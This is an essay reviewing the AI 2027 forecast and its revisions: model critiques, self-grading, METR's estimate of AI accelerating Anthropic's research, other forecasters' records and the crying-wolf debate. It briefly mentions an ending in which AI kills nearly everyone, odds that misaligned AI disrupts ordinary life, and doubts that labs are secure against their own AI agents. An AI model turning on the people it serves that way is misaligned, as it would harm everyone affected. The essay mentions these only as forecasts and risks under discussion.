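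It is hard to say how much of the correction was due to titotal. Lifland's revised model, which moved the medians two years later, went online shortly before titotal's critique, but Lifland and titotal had been in touch for weeks. The revision allowed the 10% to vary but kept the accelerating trend, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

### The wrongly drawn curve

AI 2027 also included a graph of time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online. When a new AI model landed near the curve, Kokotajlo pointed this out but warned that it was too early to draw conclusions.

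Neither of the forecasting models had produced that curve. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the forecast used 10%. The original graph also gave the newest AI model a horizon of 30 minutes when METR had measured 15, and left out the two oldest AI models. After titotal raised this, Lifland ran the simulation again and kept only the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story. Those runs looked different from the published curve, and he agreed that the curve didn't represent the model.

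The mistake made a large difference to the scenario's grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that fitted the story, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally drawn. The same data showed the forecast to be either almost exactly right or far too fast, depending on which curve was used. Without titotal's check, Lifland and Kokotajlo might have graded the forecast against the original curve, which no model had produced.

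### How the authors graded 2025

For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace multiplier, which is how fast reality moved compared with the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example of how to score a forecast's pace. The company was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion in June, but it actually reached that figure in October. The increase took six months instead of two, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted pace.

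| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Growing steadily | Probably none much larger than one from February 2025 |

The overall figure of roughly 65% depends on the method of averaging. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors considered these a worse guide. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

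The February and August grades come from different sets of questions, so the rise can't be attributed simply to reality catching up. For the August figure, the authors dropped predictions whose dates had long passed, including the mid-2025 test scores. This removed SWE-bench, one of their clearest misses. They had a good reason to drop these predictions, since an old test score is weak evidence of the current pace.

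Among the technical measures, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research had by far the worst result. The authors estimated it at only about 17% of what the scenario required by then. Their biggest error overall was about public opinion, because the share of Americans naming AI as the country's top problem had barely moved.

The authors judged most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on schedule, but those for mid-2026 did less well. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI companies and gives them priority for computing power, but nothing like that seemed to have happened. OpenBrain is also secure against organised criminals and disloyal staff by then, while the authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were secure even against their own AI agents.

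All these grades come from people with a stake in the result, who wrote the questions, decided what counted as correct and chose how to average the answers. They did publish every verdict in a spreadsheet, and an outsider who checked the scenario earlier was more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of predictions had therefore taken six months, a pace of about 83%. But the best SWE-bench score was 81% at the end of the year, so the prediction of 85% had not come true by September, and the graders marked it wrong.

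Their self-grading therefore seems honest, but honest graders can still choose between 58% and 84%. An outside grader using rules fixed in advance would remove that choice.

### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly. At the end of December 2025 it published a new model with later dates, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before AI could automate all coding. The table shows each forecaster's median date for the automated coder.

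| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December forecasts were a large shift toward later dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, a much harder milestone than an automated coder, was 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which is somewhat harder than an automated coder, was 2030.

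By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo or Lifland expected. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the new results showed a steeper trend. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that second change accounts for about six months of a total shift of roughly a year and a half, so a good part of the revision came from his impression of one model.

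In August the group reported that its dates had hardly changed, although Kokotajlo's median moved more than half a year earlier. Its methods changed more. Critics had already pointed out that forecasts based on time horizons were weak because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder needs or how sharply the trend would accelerate. Lifland and colleagues therefore added forecasts based on companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

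In their simplest uplift model, the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model's date for the automated coder is May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. An Anthropic staff survey gave a figure of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to autumn 2027. Staff surveys are also doubtful evidence. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier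 survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, since he had set the inputs before seeing the results. The group admitted that it might still have unconsciously chosen the inputs to confirm what it already believed. It felt "somewhat more confident" than before, but had to change its forecast again less than three months later.

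### The speed-up at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's team, which took no payment, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

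The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on a speedup of about 2 times but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

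METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more when it began in late 2025.

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that translated these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. A simple calculation gives the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace from 1 to about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6.

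The forecasters considered this level of speed-up about five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. If METR is right, this speed-up is strong evidence against the model. If a rival model that predicted faster progress had given the same result a 40% chance, an observer who had trusted both models equally should now favour the rival by at least ten to one.

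Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. She attributes progress to both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI doubles the overall pace by improving only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. She put the figure needed today at about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner at this pace. That is far above the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August, though her estimate covers all research work and depends on several rough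 assumptions.

For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the August model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of one arriving before 2029. They tried to find out why the August model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

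### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's report. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. As Cotra noted, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now causing most of the acceleration (80%). The speed-up of 1.7 depends on that figure.

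METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Full publication would therefore not settle the argument, but it would let outsiders check this estimate as titotal checked the timeline model, whose most serious faults were visible only to someone who read the code.

There is some reason to trust METR's version over the company's. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. But METR's staff have incentives too. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged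 that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The public evidence alone supports a faster pace at Anthropic, by an uncertain amount, but it is much less useful for identifying the cause. The AI Futures Project was founded on predictions that anyone could check, but its largest revision relies mainly on the judgement of a few people who saw documents that others can't read.

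### How other forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts the same questions about AI to experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in tournaments like Tetlock's). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

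| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
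| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculated that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

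Todd considered AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts because events moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted, while other forecasters were sometimes wrong by years. That is a real achievement, but it covers only eighteen months of fast progress. Anyone who always expects AI to advance quickly would have done well in that period, and most of the questions test that same belief. Todd also picked the comparisons after the results were known.

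The superforecasters' poor results count against the accountability argument. They have more practice than anyone at making predictions and seeing their scores, yet they did no better than people without that practice. Skill at forecasting elections and wars does not seem to carry over to AI, whose rate of improvement is changing.

Some individual forecasters did learn from their scores. Todd identified two mistakes in his forecasts. He had placed his estimates halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, but the faster one continued. He had also expected a test score of 10% to creep up to 12%, when a score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 10% to 20% as quickly as it went from 2% to 4%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

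In a similar example from the AI safety group Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved its forecast later and argued that automating all AI research before 2028 would probably require a large breakthrough. The group's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved the forecast earlier and attributed part of the earlier error to one estimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. The mistake was easy to find because the prediction was in an earlier post.

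Others in the field made revisions in the same direction. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, forecasters in early 2025 expected AGI soon, grew sceptical later that year, and began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. Meanwhile, AI had been getting a bit more useful every month. The AI Futures Project's dates moved in almost the same way as other forecasters' dates, which suggests it was reacting more to the same news as everyone else than to its own grades.

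METR's November estimate had a similar effect. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected responses from forecasters who had moved their dates earlier and from many who remained sceptical. When several people reach the same conclusion from one report, most of which they couldn't read, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Better models, but not clearly better dates

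Public criticism improved the AI Futures Project's models. The group corrected its graph, allowed for uncertainty in the accelerating trend and stopped relying on time horizons alone. It would probably have done some of this anyway, but titotal and Peter Johnson found problems that more than a hundred early reviewers had missed or left uncorrected.

It is much less clear whether the dates improved. The original model's typical date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it enough to set his own median at 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate, which favoured his judgement over his model. By November he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. If that happens, the flawed original model will have been closer than either his judgement or the improved model of December 2025.

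Errors in a forecast can cancel out. The first model may have overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025 and underestimated how quickly that would change. Correcting only the first error would make the model more defensible but its predicted date less accurate.

The errors also went in both directions. SWE-bench scores and company valuations rose more slowly than AI 2027 predicted, while revenue rose faster. AI's effect on research was far behind the scenario in February's grading but months ahead of it in November. A forecaster who is wrong in both directions should usually widen their range. Yet in August the group felt more confident, and Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of the automated coder ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

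Arrival in 2027 was well within Kokotajlo's August interval, and his median was November 2027. The METR result contradicted his model's prediction of how fast AI would be changing research by late 2026 much more than it contradicted his date.

Grading had little influence on the revisions. In August Kokotajlo counted the scenario's 75% pace as a separate reason to expect an automated coder by mid-2027, and moved his date one month earlier because of it. New models and new measurements moved it much further. The group learned mostly by watching AI, which it could have done without publishing anything. But publishing the August forecast put on public record that the group had given this result less than a 4% chance, so it couldn't later claim to have expected it.

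### If 2027 turns out to be right

AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this speedup has contributed to progress so far. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If AI had caused 80% of the acceleration throughout the year, it would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 years, or 38% of the total progress. The true share is probably lower, since METR thinks other factors mattered more at first. Counting from April 2025, when the scenario appeared, the share is at most 30%, so most of the progress since then would have happened without this speedup. If METR is right, the share should grow in 2027.

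Other researchers had explained the earlier part of the acceleration differently. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but found other explanations more likely. Todd noted that Anthropic's newest model seemed to be about five times larger than the previous one.

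The economist Karthik Tadepalli initially supported METR's conclusions, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments. A company that greatly expands its computing power for experiments can test more ideas even if AI contributes little to the research. He thinks this is a likely cause of the acceleration.

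He also points out that METR's estimate concerns only AI research. In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher leads to superintelligence within months. People who expect a slower transition usually argue that other fields require data that AI companies can't generate on their own. METR's report doesn't address this argument, so even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would confirm only the first part of the scenario, not the rapid transition to superintelligence.

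### What would settle it

The date alone won't show what caused the speed-up, because one of the group's own methods reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 just by extending the recent pace. A better test is whether the pace keeps rising. If AI is driving the speed-up, each improvement should make the next one come faster, and Anthropic's index should climb during 2027 at well over 1.9 times its old rate. If the cause was a one-time expansion of experiments or a jump in model size, the pace should level off or fall.

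Testing Tadepalli's explanation requires figures on the computing power used for experiments. METR or another evaluator could compare how fast that computing power grew at one company with how much the company's progress sped up, then do the same at OpenAI and Google. If companies with equally capable AI but different budgets for experiments speed up by similar amounts, AI is the more likely cause. Someone else also needs to see the redacted evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

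Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has changed its milestones, its measures and the set of predictions it grades, often for good reasons, so nobody can compare its accuracy from one round to the next. To test whether scoring improves forecasts, forecasters would have to give probabilities for the same questions every quarter, such as how fast a published index will rise over the next six months. An outside grader would compare their scores with those of a simple extension of the current trend, the kind of rule that beat Tetlock's experts. If the forecasters' lead over that rule grew from round to round, they would be learning. The group's own November forecast allows about four rounds before AI does the research better than they can.

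## Does a missed or revised date cost AI safety its credibility?

Most people who heard of AI 2027 probably didn't read the models behind it. They heard a year, and some later heard that the authors had changed it. Critics fear that when a named year passes without the predicted event, people who remember it will discount later warnings about AI, including sound ones from someone else.

As of the end of 2026, none of the predicted years has passed. The evidence consists of one forecast, whose authors moved its date later and then earlier again, and research on false alarms in other fields.

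### The crying-wolf argument

The complaint predates AI 2027. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was talking about a general tone of alarm and did not cite any specific date that had been missed.

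Toby Ord wrote for Forethought that academics may hope people take a named year as a median, but most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expected some complaints in 2027, because a vast number of people had heard of the AI 2027 scenario and many news outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction. He also expected the damage to spread beyond the scenario's authors. If transformative AI takes until 2035, he warned, officials may by then regard everyone who worked on its dangers as discredited.

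In mid-2025, a writer known as Valentine suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if January 2028 felt basically the same as mid-2025, people worried about AI should pause and reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine likened the proposal to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. A friend of Valentine's had compared talk about AI danger to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. Valentine guessed that people in 2028 would say timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was still just around the corner.

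Kokotajlo's record allows a rough check of that guess. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. From December 2022 until January 2025 it was 2027. If he had always predicted that AGI was a few years away, his date would have moved about a year later every year. Instead, it got earlier or stayed the same until 2025, then moved more than three years later, to December 2030, within twelve months.

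### Whether anyone has cried wolf yet

Around the time of Roose's remark, an AI safety advocate asked Twitter users for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already failed. She judged that none of the replies qualified. Some people pointed to proposals for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless, but people can propose precautions without predicting a catastrophe. Others cited OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model, although the company's main concern had been misinformation. Critics often accuse the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of false alarms, but in 2023 he predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and that forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043.

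This search reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. It also took place before AI 2027 was published, which gave critics a much better target.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Valentine's essay appeared, replied that 2028 was a poor test. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and he estimated that about 80% of registered predictions would still be open in 2028. He wrote that most forecasters didn't expect anything terrible to have happened by then.

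Another commenter answered that the public had heard mainly about AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that also pointed to 2027. Habryka agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines, and expected many people to think that the field had confidently predicted them. This weakens his first reply a good deal, because a later median in a database can't help the field's reputation if nobody reads it.

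Since Habryka wrote, 2028 has also become a fairer time to judge the AI Futures Project's forecasters, because they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If 2027 ends without one and nobody has slowed AI development, they will have been wrong about something they called likely.

If companies do slow down, the forecast won't have been tested, but the public will still see the year pass without the predicted events. Something similar happened with the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, few systems failed on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Valentine asked forecasters to say in advance how anyone could distinguish a warning that worked from one that was wrong. The AI Futures Project could do this by stating now how large a slowdown would void its forecast.

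### How much trust a quiet year should cost

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of AI 2027, had already argued in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that people are often punished too harshly for giving warnings. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that each dose might be dangerous, so none of the safe doses proved the warnings wrong.

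Alexander argues that when a warning doesn't come true, trust should fall in proportion to how confident the forecaster was. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new Western weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of Vladimir Putin using a nuclear weapon or no risk at all. After three deliveries without a nuclear strike, the probability they give the 2% theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. But three normal elections should destroy almost all trust in a pundit who gives a 90% chance of dictatorship after every election.

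The same calculation applies if 2027 passes without dramatic AI. Suppose a listener trusts a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gave a 5% chance of dramatic AI that year.

| Chance the listener thinks the forecaster gave | Trust in the forecaster after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 65% | 27% |
| 95% | 5% |

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, which implied a chance below 50% for 2027. A listener who understood this should lose only a little trust in him if 2027 proves wrong. Someone who knew only the title, "AI 2027", might have thought he was closer to 95% sure, and would lose nearly all trust in him. Most of the damage therefore depends on what people think the forecaster said.

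The first row also fits a more recent warning. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who gave "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year, for example through war or biological weapons. By Shlegeris's own figures, this will most likely not have happened by November 2027, and he will look like an alarmist.

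Alexander's argument assumes that AI will become dangerous at some point, which many sceptics deny. Some of his readers asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. The answer depends on how long the doctor thought the danger might take to appear. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. After 500 days without the event, they should still be 98% sure, but after 990 they should be only about 50% sure. Confidence should fall very little until near the end and then fall sharply, but only if the forecaster named a last day. The advocate who searched Twitter set a limit of ten years, writing that if AI able to disempower humanity hasn't appeared by then, it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf.

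### The delay stories of January 2026

After the AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of December 2025, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The reporter wrote that AI would probably write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. The reporter also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.

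Other outlets were less careful. The business magazine Inc. opened its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The AI Futures Project published a correction that named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. Several of them had compared the group's old mode (its single most likely date) with the output of its new model, which is closer to a median. Four had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site used Lifland's more cautious settings by default. The group then changed the default.

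Comparing each forecaster's median with his own earlier one gives a much smaller delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Those are delays of roughly two and a half and three and a half years, while a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have counted seven. The newspapers were right that the forecasters had moved their dates later, but they made the delay look roughly twice as long as it was.

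The correction doesn't seem to have spread widely. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. The website was minor, but its readers would have learned that he had moved his forecasts later, when by then he had twice moved them earlier.

Some people in Washington held the revision against the scenario. When Kokotajlo acknowledged that events were moving more slowly than the scenario, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus complained that the country had built its AI policy around a fantasy. This is the most direct sign that a revised date made an official trust the field less, though it comes from one of the scenario's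 fiercest critics.

Krishnan's colleague David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, didn't wait for a revision before declaring in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that these narratives had expected one leading model to take off suddenly towards AGI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his observation that five American companies were competing vigorously and his caveat that "this could change". AI 2027 places the start of the takeoff in 2027, well over a year after Sacks called the prediction wrong, so he would probably have said the same if the title had given a later date.

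### The argument over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, thought the title "AI 2027" was a mistake. He wrote that it gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, which would hurt people who had been more careful. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication.

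Kokotajlo also looked up how the team had voted on titles. He had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than the published one. Lifland defended the published title, saying that 2027 was a plausible year and roughly the most likely one, and that the team had said so clearly on the website. Alexander's launch post at Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

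Another commenter, who found the team's timelines too aggressive, told them not to worry about the title, because nobody will mind it if AI is advancing dramatically by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it isn't. I think this argument understates the difference two years would make to a forecaster whose median was 2028.

 

The group kept its audience after the delay stories, at least among journalists, who still wanted its next forecast. It gave AI 2040 first to Axios when it published the essay in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the group as the one whose earlier work Vice President JD Vance had read.

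### How people received the return to 2027

The AI Futures Project had begun to present its changes of mind as a sign of good faith. It gave its April 2026 revision the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, Lifland and colleagues announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all".

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) treated the reversal as alarming rather than embarrassing. The headline of its report, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), says that a former OpenAI researcher changed his story, but the report argued that even the most aggressive forecasters may have underestimated AI. It quoted Kokotajlo saying he felt fear, sadness and anger. It also warned that METR's figure for AI's share of the speed-up was a subjective guess.

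Sympathetic commentators mostly argued about the new evidence. Mowshowitz had little interest in earlier misses, writing that "What matters is what happens next". He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Sceptics remained unconvinced, but several gave reasons that had little to do with the changing date. Wennerberg blamed the way researchers talk about human extinction. He thought some mentioned it as casually as a fun fact, while others obscured it with dry qualifications. The audience at a book talk laughed when he asked why critics of data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other.

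The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) objected in *The Doom Franchise* that the numbers gave an old kind of apocalyptic prophecy a false look of objectivity. A month earlier, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British group that campaigns against AI, had grouped extinction warnings with Elon Musk's promise of people on Mars and Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years. Jones thought repeated alarms were making the public suspicious. In September, after a former Anthropic employee said on television that humanity might not survive five years, Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms harder to deal with.

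These are a few vocal writers, and most had made up their minds long before November. But Jones's list suggests that AI safety researchers may also lose credibility when other people's predictions fail. A reader who groups them with technology executives won't check who named a date.

### What experiments on false alarms found

Weather researchers have studied the problem for decades. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a large penalty. The volunteers saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and the researchers varied how often the recommendation was to salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

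Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Joslyn and LeClerc had reported a related result in 2012 from three experiments with the same kind of task. When forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a predicted temperature became reluctant to act. People who also saw a probability were less affected by the errors and trusted the forecast more. This suggests that forecasters who publish distributions may lose less trust when they are wrong, if their audience sees the distribution.

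Field studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

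JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would.

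One study used casualties from real storms, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The other surveyed people about their beliefs, and respondents may overstate how sensibly they behave. Together the studies suggest that repeated false alarms can do harm but don't necessarily do so.

A missed AI date probably damages credibility more than a false tornado warning does. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a miss can make people doubt the danger itself, whereas everyone in Oklahoma knows that tornadoes exist and a false alarm only casts doubt on one forecast. But the road-salting volunteers met false alarms repeatedly within one session, while most people will hear about a missed AI date once, if at all. Even if all of the AI 2027 website's nearly one million early visitors had been American adults, they would have made up less than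 half a percent of the country's adults.

### Experiments on AI timelines

No published experiment appears to have measured how people respond to a missed AI date. The closest experiment tested how they respond when they first hear a date. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of Americans that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and gave another group no date. The dates made little difference to support for policies such as worker retraining and a universal basic income.

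If a nearer date barely changes what the public wants from government, forecasters gain little by putting an early year in a title and should be less willing to risk their credibility by doing so. The experiment did not measure how officials and researchers respond, and they may respond more strongly than the public.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a claim close to Marcus's. They showed different headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. But each person saw the headlines only once, so the experiments can't show whether people grow tired of such warnings over the years.

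### Warnings that come too late or say too little

Forecasters can also lose trust by naming a date that is too late. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States. Those who thought the warning system raised more false alarms or missed more tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would respond to the next warning.

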